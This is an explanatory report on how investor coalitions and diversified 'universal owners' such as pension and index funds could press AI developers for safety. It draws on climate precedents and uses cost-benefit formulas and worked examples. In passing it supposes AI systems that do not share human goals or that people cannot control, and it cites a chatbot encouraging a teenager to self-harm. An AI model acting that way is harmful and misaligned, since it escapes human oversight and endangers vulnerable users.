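# Investor coalitions and diversified owners as a way to press many AI companies for safety

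## How investors press companies they do not control

Investors who own only a small part of a company can try to change its conduct through meetings, letters and votes, a practice called shareholder engagement. An investor coalition is a standing body through which many such investors press the same companies for the same things. The best-known coalitions formed to address climate change, and investors could in principle use similar ones to press companies that develop artificial intelligence. The investors that matter most here hold small stakes in a very wide range of companies: pension funds, sovereign wealth funds (which invest a state's money) and the managers of index funds (which buy every share in a market index).

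### Who owns the shares and who votes them

A chain of institutions usually connects a saver to a company. A teacher, for example, pays into a pension fund, which is an asset owner, meaning an institution that holds money for its own beneficiaries. The pension fund hires an asset manager, a firm that invests other people's money for a fee. The manager buys the shares and usually votes them too, unless the contract provides otherwise. At a company's annual meeting, shareholders elect directors and vote on executives' pay and any resolutions on the ballot. Most investors vote by proxy, sending instructions beforehand instead of attending in person.

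The three largest managers of index funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, are known as the Big Three. They hold roughly 15–16% of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, according to Illian (2026) in *Say on Pay*. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* puts their share of the whole US market at about 20%. Their share of the votes is larger than their share of the stock because many other owners don't vote. Illian cites research in which about 71% of retail shareholders and 9% of institutions did not. If a manager holds 20% of a company and the owners of another 20% don't vote, the manager casts a quarter of the votes. Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *The Specter of the Giant Three*, found that the Big Three together cast close to a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Extrapolating from past growth, they thought the figure could reach 40% within two decades.

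The three firms together hold a quarter of the votes. This does not give them control, but a resolution they all oppose needs two-thirds of everyone else's votes to pass.

Managers use this power very differently. In the year to June 2025, Vanguard supported 97.6% of US executive pay packages, State Street 96.6% and BlackRock 94%. Legal & General, a British manager, supported 9%, and the Swiss bank UBS 29%. Executive pay is a very different issue from AI safety, but the spread in Illian's figures suggests that a pension fund's votes depend a good deal on whom it chooses to cast them.

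US managers may soon vote less. In December 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, issued its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. Under this guidance, a manager and an index fund can agree that the manager will not vote, will only abstain, or will vote only on certain matters. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes two alternatives that the SEC also endorsed. In mirror voting, the manager votes in the same proportions as other shareholders. In pass-through voting, the fund's own investors choose a voting policy and the manager divides the fund's votes to match.

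Vanguard's pass-through programme, which lets fund investors choose a voting policy, had 507,000 participants with $151.3 billion by the end of July 2026, up from 82,000 with $9 billion a year earlier. The choice is available for about $4 trillion (Vanguard 2026), so investors have used it for under 4% of the eligible money. Weighted by assets, 38% of their selections went to a policy of voting as the company's board recommends. If the practice spread, campaigners who now have to persuade three firms would have to persuade a large number of investors, who so far seem inclined to support management.

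### From a private meeting to a sale

An investor who wants a company to change something normally starts privately, by meeting with or writing to executives or a director. This costs little and lets the company give way without embarrassment. But the company can also agree and then do nothing, since outsiders don't know what the investor asked for.

An investor can put more pressure on a company by going public. It can publish its letter to the company, speak at the annual meeting or announce in advance how it will vote. Other shareholders then learn of the dispute and may want to join it.

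Investors can force a vote on an issue by filing a shareholder proposal. In the United States these proposals are usually not binding, so a board can ignore even a majority vote, though the same shareholders will vote when its members are next up for election. Proponents rely on SEC Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include qualifying proposals in their own proxy materials. The rule's future was in dispute in December 2026, when the shareholder advocate McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, urged Congress to oppose the SEC's rescission of it.

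The number of proposals submitted was already falling, from 951 in 2025 to 789 in 2026, according to data from the voting-services firm Broadridge that Almazora cites. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports from the same firm's data that average support rose to 27.9%. That average covers very different subjects, however. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) puts support for governance proposals at around 30% in 2025, and support for environmental and social proposals at 11.6%, down from 18.8% in 2023.

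Voting against directors threatens their seats, unlike voting for a shareholder proposal. *Divergent Mandates* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) ranks it as the most powerful tool an investor has, but investors seldom use it. Directors won 95.3% support on average in 2025, according to Georgeson's *2025 Investor Voting Report* (2025), and Vanguard opposed fewer than one director in twenty.

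An investor can go further and nominate rival candidates for the board. Such contests are expensive, and the Big Three rarely side with the challenger. In the data that Semafor reported, Vanguard backed 8.6% of rival candidates, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%. Challengers sometimes succeed, as in the 2021 shareholder revolt at ExxonMobil. The SEC warned the three firms over their part in that revolt but decided not to charge them (Almazora, 2026, *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*).

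The last option is to sell the shares. An index fund generally cannot do this while the company stays in the index. A pension fund that can choose its holdings can sell, but the buyer gets the voting rights and may well care less about the issue.

### Climate Action 100+: shareholders pressing other companies

A company can easily put off an investor who owns 1% of it, and if forty investors make forty different requests, it can pick the easiest. Climate Action 100+ was an attempt to fix both problems. It began in December 2017 as a five-year campaign to make the largest corporate emitters of greenhouse gases act on climate change, and its backers later extended it to 2030. Its *Signatory Handbook* (2023) reports over 700 signatories with $68 trillion under management as of June 2023, and its *Progress Update 2025* (2025) reports more than 600 signatories.

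Five existing investor networks run Climate Action 100+, which is not a legal entity and owns no shares. The networks are the Asia Investor Group on Climate Change, Ceres (United States), the Investor Group on Climate Change (Australia and New Zealand), the Institutional Investors Group on Climate Change (Europe) and the Principles for Responsible Investment (global). The steering committee consists of the networks' five chief executives and ten investor representatives, two chosen by each network.

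The organisers chose the targets, called focus companies, by ranking the thousand largest companies in a global share index by emissions, including those of their suppliers and customers, and keeping the top hundred. In 2018 signatories nominated 60 more that they thought mattered most to their portfolios, which is why the name has a plus sign. After some additions and removals, the list stood at 170 in mid-2023. Climate Action 100+ said these companies endanger investors in two ways. A company that fails to adapt may lose money, which hurts its owners. A company's emissions may also damage the whole economy, which hurts investors through everything else they own.

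Investors make the same three requests of every focus company. The first two are for a board that is clearly accountable for climate risk and for emissions cuts in line with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. The third was for better disclosure until 2023, and since then investors have also asked companies to carry out transition plans (Climate Action 100+, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024). The coalition's benchmark scores the companies on a common scale so that investors in different countries can start from the same assessment.

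Small teams do the work. A lead investor draws up a yearly plan for one company, with objectives and options for escalation, and tries to meet the company at least twice a year. Contributing investors help with analysis and attend the meetings. A signatory may also engage a company alone if it keeps the others informed. Asset managers must take part in at least one engagement a year or risk removal from the list. Asset owners may join only as supporters, who endorse the goals and ask their managers to join. Anyone can leave at any time by notifying a network.

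Members do not pool their votes. When a shareholder proposal or a director's election concerns the three goals, a lead investor can publish a statement about it and ask a network to flag the vote on the coalition's website. The flag does not recommend how to vote. For legal reasons, the coalition also restricts how signatories speak for one another. A signatory may tell a company that its engagement is part of an initiative of investors with $68 trillion, but may not claim that those investors back the engagement.

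So the coalition's size overstates its influence. The campaign group Majority Action (2022) identified four flagged resolutions, at Chevron, Dominion Energy, Duke Energy and Caterpillar, that would have won a majority if some of the coalition's largest members had not voted against them. BlackRock, then a member, opposed all four, and State Street opposed three. Members also undercut each other in private meetings. An investor from the Dutch asset manager MN told Hart Energy that he and fellow members had pressed Shell to do more on emissions, but Shell later told him that other members had privately told it to carry on as it was.

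### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance: lenders pledging for themselves

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had a goal and date similar to those of Climate Action 100+, but its members made a different kind of promise. The UN Environment Programme Finance Initiative (UNEP FI) convened it in April 2021, and banks ran it. It started with 43 banks, according to Climate Action's *UNEP-FI announces launch Net-Zero Banking Alliance with 43 major banks*, and passed 100 within nine months. At one point UNEP FI counted 145 members in 44 countries, with 41% of the world's banking assets. Membership peaked at nearly 150, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

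The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's *NZBA Commitment Statement* (2021), which each bank's chief executive had to sign, committed members to align the emissions from their lending and investment with net zero by 2050. Most of these are "financed emissions", which means that if a bank lends to a cement maker, part of the cement maker's emissions count as the bank's. The original text did not cover helping clients sell shares and bonds, a large gap for an investment bank.

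A bank had 18 months from joining to set its first targets for 2030, starting with the sectors where its clients polluted most, and 36 months to cover all or most of nine sectors, from coal and oil to farming and property. It then had to publish its progress every year, and a transition plan within twelve months of setting targets. A bank could depart from the detailed guidelines if it explained why. According to UNEP FI, changing the guidelines required a two-thirds majority in a vote in which at least half the members took part.

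### Why the difference matters

Outsiders often confuse the two models. Ballotpedia's *Climate Action 100+*, for example, describes the coalition's signatories as committed to moving their own portfolios to net zero. The signatory statement commits investors to make requests of focus companies, but it contains no net-zero pledge for the investors' own portfolios.

Who pays depends on whether a coalition's members press other companies to change or pledge to change their own business. When a shareholder asks a steelmaker to cut emissions, the steelmaker bears the cost directly, and the shareholder is affected only through its small stake. A bank that turns away an oil client loses the fee itself, and a bank outside the alliance can take the business. The bank has also published a numerical target that anyone can check it against, whereas a lukewarm member of Climate Action 100+ can attend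 two meetings a year and vote as it likes. A pledge about one's own business is more demanding and probably more meaningful while it lasts, but it also gives members stronger reasons to leave.

Climate Action 100+ and the banking alliance both lost prominent members. Climate Action 100+ was still operating in 2025, but the alliance turned its requirements into recommendations that year, AFP reported, and closed in October after a vote of its members. Two cases are not enough to establish that the form of the promise made the difference, since the alliance also depended more on a few very large banks. Barclays complained when it left that most of the global banks had already gone. An engagement team can still meet its company after losing a large member, but a common standard for banks is much less useful once it no longer covers the biggest lenders.

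The problem of the bank and its oil client also arises among the AI companies that investors would press. Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, compete for the same customers. If a pension fund persuades one of them to test a model for three more months before release, the others can still release theirs and may take its customers. If they do, and the fund owns shares in them too, it has moved money between its own holdings with little gain in safety. A demand made to all the developers at once would avoid this, but no small shareholder acting alone can make one with much force. Investors have so far mostly pressed companies one at a time. Georgeson recorded multiple AI-related shareholder proposals for the first time in 2025 and classed them as social proposals, a category in which support had been falling.

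## The case that owners of the whole market should demand safer AI

A pension fund that asks AI developers to test their models for longer is asking companies it partly owns to earn less. Trustees must look after their members' money, so they need a financial reason to do this. Universal-owner theory offers one. A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. If an AI developer's conduct endangers the other companies in the portfolio, the owner may gain when the developer behaves more safely, even though the developer's own shares lose value.

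### From takeovers to catastrophes

The idea grew out of an argument about takeovers. Robert Monks, a former US pensions regulator, and Nell Minow observed that when one company buys another, the target's shares go up and the buyer's go down, so an institution that owns both makes no profit. In *Power and Accountability* (1991), they argued that large institutions made up so much of the market that they could no longer gain much by outguessing other investors, and could add value only by improving companies they would hold more or less permanently.

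*Pension Funds as Universal Owners* (Urwin, 2011) credits the same pair with first using the term "universal owner", in a 1996 book. They wrote there that pension funds can care about pollution and job training, which the owner of a single company would see as costs that make the company less competitive (quoted in *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon, 2022).

In *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism*, Hawley and Williams (1997) reported that pension funds, mutual funds and other fiduciaries owned over half the equity of the 1,000 largest US companies. In a later paper, quoted in Gosling's *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (2024), they argued that a universal owner in effect owns a sample of the economy. It therefore bears the cost of any inefficiency in the economy and shares in any improvement.

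The relevant costs are externalities, which a company's conduct imposes on others and the company does not bear itself. Urwin reports an estimate that the 3,000 largest listed companies caused $2.15 trillion of environmental damage in 2008, or 6.7% of their revenue. About two-thirds of that came from greenhouse gas emissions, priced at an assumed $85 a ton, so the total depends heavily on that price. Urwin also admits that few funds were using the theory, partly because they found the financial case hard to express and check.

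Quigley (2019) later extended the theory in *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* to include "fat-tail" events, which are rare but so damaging that they can account for much of an investor's expected losses. Quigley also distinguished universal owners, such as pension funds, from the "universal managers" who run index funds for them, and argued that the managers' incentives discourage them from dealing with catastrophic risks.

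### Why diversifying and selling don't help

Owning many companies protects an investor from trouble at any one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company's yearly return swings by 30% (one standard deviation) for reasons of its own, and that a further swing of 15% hits all companies together. Call the first figure s and the second m. For n equal holdings, the variance of the whole portfolio is

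m² + s²/n

With one company, the portfolio's standard deviation is about 34%. With a hundred it is 15.3%, and with ten thousand it is 15.0%. Adding companies shrinks the s term towards zero but does not change m. Economists call s idiosyncratic risk and m systematic risk.

Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, concludes from this that an index fund should leave the performance of single companies to others and use its votes to reduce m. If Burger King improves its restaurants, it mostly takes customers from McDonald's, and a fund that owns both gains little. His main example is a large bank. An activist investor may want the bank to take bigger risks for higher returns, and a shareholder who owned only that bank might agree. But the financial crisis of 2007–09 showed that one bank's failure can cause losses across a whole portfolio, so Gordon thinks the index fund may do better to side with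 the cautious management.

This would be less of a departure than it sounds. Gordon points out that large investors already apply uniform rules to every company they own, such as opposing shares with unequal votes. Some companies would probably do better with an exception, but investors expect the rule to pay off across the portfolio. In a reply to critics, also titled *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2023) conceded that institutions and politics limit how deeply asset managers can engage on such risks, but maintained that law and practice had already moved beyond focusing on single firms.

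Selling the shares doesn't solve the problem either. It protects a fund from a fall in the AI developer's share price, but the fund still owns the banks, hospitals, utilities and retailers that the developer's models could harm. Gordon similarly argues that in a severe climate crisis, losses across the portfolio would far exceed whatever a fund had gained by avoiding oil companies. He would accept selling only where it reduces the underlying risk more than voting does.

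Any shareholder can make the simpler argument that when a company harms others, it often hurts itself too. At the worst point after its 2010 oil spill, BP had lost around half its market value, according to Urwin, a loss to shareholders whether or not they were diversified. *Universal Owners, Shareholder Primacy, and Stakeholderism* (Irvin, 2022) uses this argument to distinguish universal owners from ordinary environmental, social and governance (ESG) investors. ESG investors treat harm to others as a risk that the company will one day lose money through regulation or a damaged reputation, whereas universal owners already lose money from it through their other holdings.

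For AI, the two arguments diverge as the harm gets larger. A developer that faces lawsuits over a faulty product has its own reasons to fix it. But a company can't lose more than it has, and its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If a catastrophe would cost many times what the developer is worth, other people will bear most of the loss whatever the courts decide. An investor who owns only the developer has no financial reason to care about the loss they bear.

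### When a safety demand pays

A simple condition captures the theory. Suppose an owner holds a share a of an AI developer and a share b of the rest of the market. A safety demand costs the developer C in value and spares the rest of the market an expected loss of B. The owner gains when

b × B > a × C

An index fund holds about the same share of every company, so a and b cancel and the condition becomes B > C. A fund that owns 0.1% of every company therefore has the same reason to support the demand as one that owns 10%, though it has far less power to get it met. A founder whose fortune is nearly all in the developer has a b close to zero, so the benefit to the rest of the market would have to be extremely large to satisfy the condition.

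Here is an example with invented numbers. The whole stock market is worth $100 trillion, AI developers make up 10% of it, and a fund owns 1% of every company. The fund wants all the developers to test their models for longer, which would cost them 2% of their value, or $200 billion. The testing would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the catastrophe would destroy 30% of the value of all other companies. The testing would therefore spare those companies an expected loss of 1% × 30% × $90 trillion, or $270 billion. The fund would lose $2 billion on its AI shares but avoid an expected loss of $2.7 billion on its other shares, for an expected net gain of $0.7 billion.

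The answer changes as AI developers take up more of the market:

| AI developers' share of the market | Value they lose (C) | Expected loss spared elsewhere (B) | Result for a fund owning 1% of everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $100 billion | $285 billion | gains $1.85 billion |
| 10% | $200 billion | $270 billion | gains $0.7 billion |
| 13% | $260 billion | $261 billion | breaks even |
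| 20% | $400 billion | $240 billion | loses $1.6 billion |
| 30% | $600 billion | $210 billion | loses $3.9 billion |

As the developers grow, the same 2% costs owners more, and a smaller share of their portfolios lies outside those companies to be protected. The financial case for restraining AI companies therefore weakens as they become more successful, unless the danger also grows.

A fund that is more heavily invested in AI developers than in other companies sooner reaches the point where safer AI costs it more than it saves. If it owns 2% of the developers and 1% of everything else, even at a 10% market share it pays $4 billion to save $2.7 billion.

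The result is also very sensitive to the guesses. If the testing lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point instead of one, the $0.7 billion gain becomes a $0.65 billion loss, and nobody can measure such probabilities to within half a point. But the table omits the damage a catastrophe would do to the developers themselves. If it would wipe them out, the testing is worth 1% of their value to them, so their net cost halves and the break-even share rises from 13% to 23%.

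B also has to be a net figure, and this may be the weakest point in the argument as applied to AI. The rest of the market includes chipmakers and data-centre owners, which lose orders if developers slow down. It also includes all the companies that hoped to raise profits by using better models. If the danger is small enough, the same formula implies that an owner of the whole market should ask for faster development.

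Gordon's version is somewhat more favorable to safety demands. The formula values a 1% chance of losing $100 at $1, but most investors would pay more than that to avoid a crash that hits everything they own at once. So they might reasonably accept a demand even if b × B is slightly less than a × C.

### Condon's sum for two oil companies

The law professor Madison Condon (2021) applied this kind of calculation to actual companies in *Externalities and the Common Owner*. She imagined BlackRock forcing Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40%, and assumed that each company's share price would fall by 20% as a result, which would cost BlackRock $6.3 billion.

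To estimate the benefit, she used DICE, a model of the climate and the economy by the economist William Nordhaus. She ran it once with business as usual and once with 1% of industrial emissions removed every year until 2100. She then added up the difference in damages over a hundred years, discounted it at 7% a year and calculated BlackRock's share, which came to $9.7 billion. After subtracting its losses on the two holdings that would become less valuable, BlackRock would gain $3.4 billion.

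Condon called this an oversimplification, and it leaves out how the oil market would respond. Other producers, including state-owned ones, could pump the oil that Exxon and Chevron left in the ground. Gordon credits this objection to the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock. If damages fall in proportion to emissions, BlackRock would lose money once other producers replaced more than about 35% of the cut in production.

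The $9.7 billion figure may also be too low. In a March 2025 lecture that the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI) reviewed, Condon criticised DICE for badly underestimating catastrophes, partly because it leaves out tipping points such as the collapse of ice sheets. The calculation is best read as showing that an intervention of this kind could pay, not that this one would.

Condon also looked at how shareholders behave. People with most of their money in oil companies seem to support climate resolutions less than diversified institutions do, as the theory predicts. If emissions cuts were good for the companies themselves, these people should want them. This evidence is not conclusive because, as Gordon notes, other scholars think index funds vote for climate resolutions to attract younger customers.

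### Is an AI developer more like a bank or an oil company?

Gordon distinguishes risks that one company can cause alone from risks that many companies cause together, and this distinction matters a great deal for AI. A large bank can set off a financial crisis by itself, as Lehman Brothers did in 2008, so making one bank safer directly protects the portfolio. Pressing one oil company to protect the climate helps mainly if others follow, because no single company can cause a climate crisis.

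AI developers resemble both banks and oil companies. Like a bank, one developer could cause a disaster alone, for example by releasing a model that helps attackers shut down power grids, so a shareholder who got that developer to fix the problem would remove a real danger. A developer is more like an oil company when its customers can move to a rival whose model is just as dangerous, because B is then close to zero while the developer still bears C. Under the formula, demands are therefore more worthwhile if they apply to all developers at once, or if the precautions are so cheap that customers don't leave. Even a joint demand would not reach developers that have no public shareholders.

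### How investors have applied the theory to AI

The theorists counted AI as a systemic risk before most investors were thinking about it. Gosling reports that Jon Lukomnik and James Hawley listed it in a 2021 book alongside climate change, drug-resistant infections, deforestation, gender diversity and mining safety. The length of that list is a reason for caution, since an investor can describe almost any cause as a systemic risk. Gosling accepts the theory in principle but would first ask whether reaching the goal would improve portfolio returns and whether investors have the power to reach it.

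Advocates of universal ownership have made a rough estimate of the expected loss from the worst case. They assume a 20% chance that someone develops smarter-than-human AI in the coming decades, a 50% chance that this AI does not share human goals, and a 50% chance that investors lose everything if it doesn't. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of 5% of the portfolio. If AI companies make up a fifth of the portfolio, the owner could give up 25% of those companies' value to avoid that loss and still break even.

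These are guesses, and an owner should pay the full 25% only for a demand that removes the danger completely. If the demand removes a tenth of the danger, it is worth at most 2.5% of the AI companies' value. That is still a lot of money, and would probably pay for far more safety research than developers do now. But it would not justify stopping development, as someone might think from reading the 25% figure.

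The same advocates worry that the campaign could backfire. To convince investors that AI might destroy their portfolios, campaigners have to convince them that it will be extremely powerful. Some investors may respond by investing more in AI and pressing developers to hurry.

Pension funds have adopted a milder form of the theory. Railpen, which manages £34 billion for 350,000 members of the UK railway pension schemes, described itself as a universal owner when it published a report on AI in 2025 with the consultancy Chronos Sustainability. Railpen said it had a duty to its members to act on AI risks that could affect the wider economy as well as the companies it owns, according to the trade publication IPE. In September 2026 it published a second report, *Navigating AI*, on how investors can assess companies' exposure and governance. IPE reported that Railpen is prioritising AI governance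 and cybersecurity in its 2026–2030 stewardship programme.

The pensions and insurance company Scottish Widows treats AI as an emerging systemic governance risk, according to Thomas Abrams of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), the global investor network that helps run Climate Action 100+. Michael Yamoah of EOS at Federated Hermes, which engages with companies on behalf of investors with $2.4 trillion, argued on PRI's podcast *The Responsibility of Investing* that AI will reach a universal owner's portfolio because it affects the whole economy.

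None of these statements estimates B or C, and they mostly concern harms less severe than catastrophe. Railpen's 2025 report set out to build a framework of risk controls for the responsible use of AI, which is mainly a matter for the companies that buy it. An investor can ask a bank to check its AI systems properly because doing so protects the bank's own shareholders. The investor needs the theory of universal ownership only to justify the harder request that a frontier developer give up profit to protect companies it has nothing to do with. Railpen has a stake on both sides of that request, and told Funds Europe that its own investments reflect the long-term opportunities it sees in AI.

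### Which harms reach the portfolio

Cyberattacks fit the theory best. On the PRI podcast, Oumou Ly of the University of California, Berkeley, said that AI has made attacks faster and more convincing, and that they now take much less skill and money. Many of the victims are listed companies, and so are many of their insurers. The AI developer bears almost none of the cost unless it is liable, while a universal owner loses money on many of its holdings.

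Financial disruption would also hurt a diversified portfolio, but it is less clear that safety demands reduce this risk. Ly argued that AI is becoming so important to the market that an operational failure or a shortage of resources could shock share prices generally. A developer that tests its models well is less likely to suffer an operational failure. But if investors have paid high prices because they expect rapid progress, news of a long delay could itself cause share prices to fall.

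A catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people can't control, would damage nearly everything a universal owner holds. The formula still undercounts the harm, because a portfolio can't fall by more than 100%, so an economic collapse that wipes out shareholders counts the same as human extinction. It also discounts future losses. At the 7% rate Condon used, a dollar lost in thirty years counts for about 13 cents today.

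Many other harms barely affect a diversified owner's portfolio. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, or someone uses an image generator to humiliate a classmate, other companies' share prices hardly change. The developer may have to pay compensation, but that is an ordinary company risk. Gordon, who is sympathetic to the theory, lists the reasons why portfolio losses don't reflect all the harm to society: people have interests apart from their portfolios, share ownership is concentrated among the wealthy, and much of the economy is privately held. In a climate example from Condon's 2025 lecture, BlackRock's own exposure to losses was estimated at about $8.2 billion, while the damage to the world from its investments could exceed $900 billion, so an owner that considered only its own losses would count less than 1% of the harm.

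With jobs, what benefits the portfolio may even hurt the people it belongs to. Chris Jurgens of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, cited on the same podcast a warning from Anthropic's chief executive that AI could disrupt up to half of entry-level jobs within five years. An employer that replaces staff with software cuts its costs, and its shares may rise. The pension fund then does well while some of its younger members lose their jobs. Gordon tentatively includes social instability among the risks that a diversified investor should try to reduce, and mass unemployment could eventually hurt the portfolio through unrest or weak spending. But the rise in profits would be immediate, while the harm would depend on a long chain of events and be hard for a trustee to quantify.

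## The case that diversified owners will not or cannot do it

The universal-owner case holds only if an owner can weigh the cost of a safety demand against the damage it prevents, will act on the result, and can get AI developers to comply. Sceptics doubt all three conditions. Most of them are law professors writing about climate change, and several share the campaigners' goal but think investors can't achieve it. Some of their arguments are stronger when applied to AI, and a few are much weaker.

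### Gosling's double test

Gosling turned the theory into two tests that a fund should apply before acting on it. Test A requires a credible, evidence-based path from reducing a risk to better risk-adjusted returns on the whole portfolio. Test B requires evidence that investors have the tools to reduce the risk without exposing their clients to excessive costs. A demand has to pass both, because if investors pursue a goal that would raise returns but that they can't achieve, their clients bear the cost without any benefit.

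He applied the tests to the most common climate goal among investors, limiting warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Test A gave a mixed result. The UN's climate science panel found that keeping warming below 2°C instead of letting it reach 3°C would raise world output in 2100 by 2% to 13%. Limiting warming to 1.5°C instead of 2°C added less than 5% in every study, with a median of about 2%.

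But a pension fund owns shares, and share prices may not follow world output. The asset manager abrdn estimated in 2021 that shares were about 1% overvalued if governments kept to current policies, 3% if they held warming to 2°C, and 5% if the world reached net zero by 2050. Companies pay for the transition early, but most of the damage it avoids would come decades later, so investors discount it heavily. Norway's sovereign wealth fund estimated that the transition needed to limit warming to 1.5°C would cost it 8% of its portfolio, while physical damage from about 4°C of warming would cost it 4%.

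Gosling agrees with critics who call these studies complacent, but he concludes only that a trustee could reasonably doubt that 1.5°C is the best goal for the portfolio. He is more negative about Test B because the research he reviewed suggests that investors have very little influence over the climate. He still thinks the danger of runaway warming justifies more modest goals, which funds could pursue by pressing companies for realistic plans and governments for better policy.

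### The same tests applied to AI

Gosling applied his tests only to climate change, so what follows is an inference from them and not a finding of his.

Whether a demand passes Test A depends largely on what it would require. Publishing the results of safety tests and letting outsiders check them would cost little compared with what the developers are worth, so even a tiny reduction in the chance of a catastrophe would justify the expense. Holding back a finished model for six months could cost billions, and a trustee would need some evidence of how much danger the delay removes. Climate trustees can at least argue over competing damage estimates, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes on which to base an estimate. A demand for such a delay therefore probably fails Test A for now, whatever the true danger.

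AI investors have one clear advantage on Test B, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a coalition could meet all the listed ones in a week. But the coalition also has to worry about the companies it can't reach.

Tröger (2026), in *Systematic Stewardship on the Waterbed*, models what happens when investors press some companies and not others. The pressure works like a carbon price that only the targeted companies pay. They cut emissions, their costs rise and they supply less. The market price then goes up, so their rivals produce more. Input prices can have a similar effect. If activists persuade some builders to use less cement, cement gets cheaper and other builders buy more. Total emissions may fall, stay the same or rise, depending on how much the rivals can expand and how dirty they are. Tröger expects investor pressure to have similar limits for other harms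 that companies impose on outsiders.

AI looks vulnerable to this, since a developer that delays a model frees up chips for its rivals and sends them customers. But some precautions, such as guarding models against theft or refusing to help with biological weapons, barely change a developer's sales or costs. Investors could usefully ask for such precautions even if they can influence only some developers, though a single careless company they can't influence could still cause the catastrophe.

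### A manager keeps a fee's worth of the gain

Even if a demand passes both tests, someone has to do the work of pressing it. At an index fund, that person is the manager, who earns a fee and doesn't share directly in the returns.

In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), Bebchuk and Hirst imagine a manager who holds $1 billion of a company's shares and could raise the company's value by 0.1% through better stewardship. The fund's investors would gain $1 million, so they would want the manager to spend up to that amount. But the manager's annual fee is 0.1% of assets, so it would earn an extra $1,000 a year, which is worth $10,000 today at a 10% discount rate. The manager therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $10,000, enough to employ one person for a small part of a year.

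More generally, suppose the manager keeps a fraction θ of any gain. Investors want it to keep spending on stewardship until the last dollar brings in one dollar, but the manager stops when the last dollar brings in 1/θ dollars. In the example θ is 1%, so the manager turns down any stewardship that returns less than $100 for each dollar spent.

Competition doesn't fix this. If BlackRock improves a company, a Vanguard fund that tracks the same index gains just as much and pays nothing. BlackRock can't charge more for the improvement, because its investors could get the same return from Vanguard.

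The Big Three's staffing in 2019 fits the theory. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated the spending by assuming that each employee cost $300,000 a year:

| | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stewardship staff | 45 | 21 | 12 |
| Companies held worldwide | 11,246 | 13,225 | 12,191 |
| Companies per staff member | 250 | 630 | 1,016 |
| Stewardship spending | $13.5 million | $6.3 million | $3.6 million |
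| Spending as a share of fees | 0.15% | 0.18% | 0.14% |

If Vanguard's staff had divided their time equally, each company would have received less than half a working day a year.

Managers also have reasons to avoid conflict with companies. The Big Three earn a lot of money from companies' retirement plans, and an executive may remember who voted against the board. In the example above, if opposing the board would cost the manager more than $10,000 in lost business, the manager gains by going along with the board, even though its investors lose $1 million. Large technology companies have many employees with retirement savings, so managers are probably at least as tempted to go along with their boards.

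Other scholars reply that the Big Three hold such large stakes that even a tiny fee gives them more reason to oversee companies than most shareholders have. Bebchuk and Hirst partly agree. They think index funds oversee companies better than scattered individuals would, and that professional norms and reputation also make fund managers try harder. They claim only that fund managers do much less than their own investors would want.

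A fund manager also stands to gain more when the whole portfolio is at stake, but its expected reward depends on how much its own efforts change the outcome. In the invented example of longer testing, a fund with 1% of a $100 trillion market had an expected net gain of $0.7 billion. If the manager's efforts decided the outcome and it kept 1% of that gain, it would receive $7 million, enough to hire more than twenty specialists. If its efforts raised the chance of success by only one percentage point, the expected reward would be $70,000, less than a quarter of one specialist's salary.

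The problem is smaller for a pension fund that votes its own shares, because it works for its members and doesn't earn a percentage fee. Gosling concentrates on asset owners for this reason. Asset owners can also write AI safety into their contracts with asset managers. Because there are so few frontier developers to follow, several funds could share the cost of a small expert team.

### Losses that never reach the index

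Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, argues that index funds would do little about climate change even if managers served their investors perfectly. Insiders owned more than 5% of the shares in two-thirds of the 253 oil, gas and coal companies he studied from a broad global index. Outside the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, insiders owned more than 20% in 94% of the companies. Many other emitters are not listed. Insiders with stakes this large can often block what index funds want, and founders who control an AI developer's votes are in an even stronger position.

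Index funds also lose little money from harm in much of the world. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output, but produce only 8% of the revenues behind BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds.

Discounting reduces the incentive much further. Tallarita imagines a fund that owns 1% of the world economy and could help produce $1 trillion of benefits in 2150. At a discount rate of 2%, within the range that most experts recommend for climate damage, the fund would pay up to $809 million in 2023. At 7%, roughly the stock market's discount rate, it would pay no more than $2 million.

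The last two objections are much weaker for AI. If dangerous systems arrive within five years, a dollar of damage still counts for 71 cents at the 7% rate. An AI-assisted attack on banks or power grids could easily hit the rich countries where most listed companies do business. An index fund would then have a sizeable loss of its own to avoid.

Tallarita's third objection applies fully to AI. An asset manager runs hundreds of funds and owes a duty to each. Tallarita examined the Big Three index funds with the largest holdings in ExxonMobil and estimated that many would lose money from a measure that hurt oil companies but helped the overall market. A technology fund would likewise lose money from a costly safety demand that helped the same manager's whole-market fund. The manager could vote the two funds' shares differently, but then fewer votes would support the demand.

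### Directors and trustees have duties to different people

Even if the investors agree on a demand and put it to a developer's board, the directors owe their duties to the company. As Kahan and Rock argue in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (2023), US corporate law focuses on one firm at a time, so a director can't justify harming the company by pointing to gains on its shareholders' other investments.

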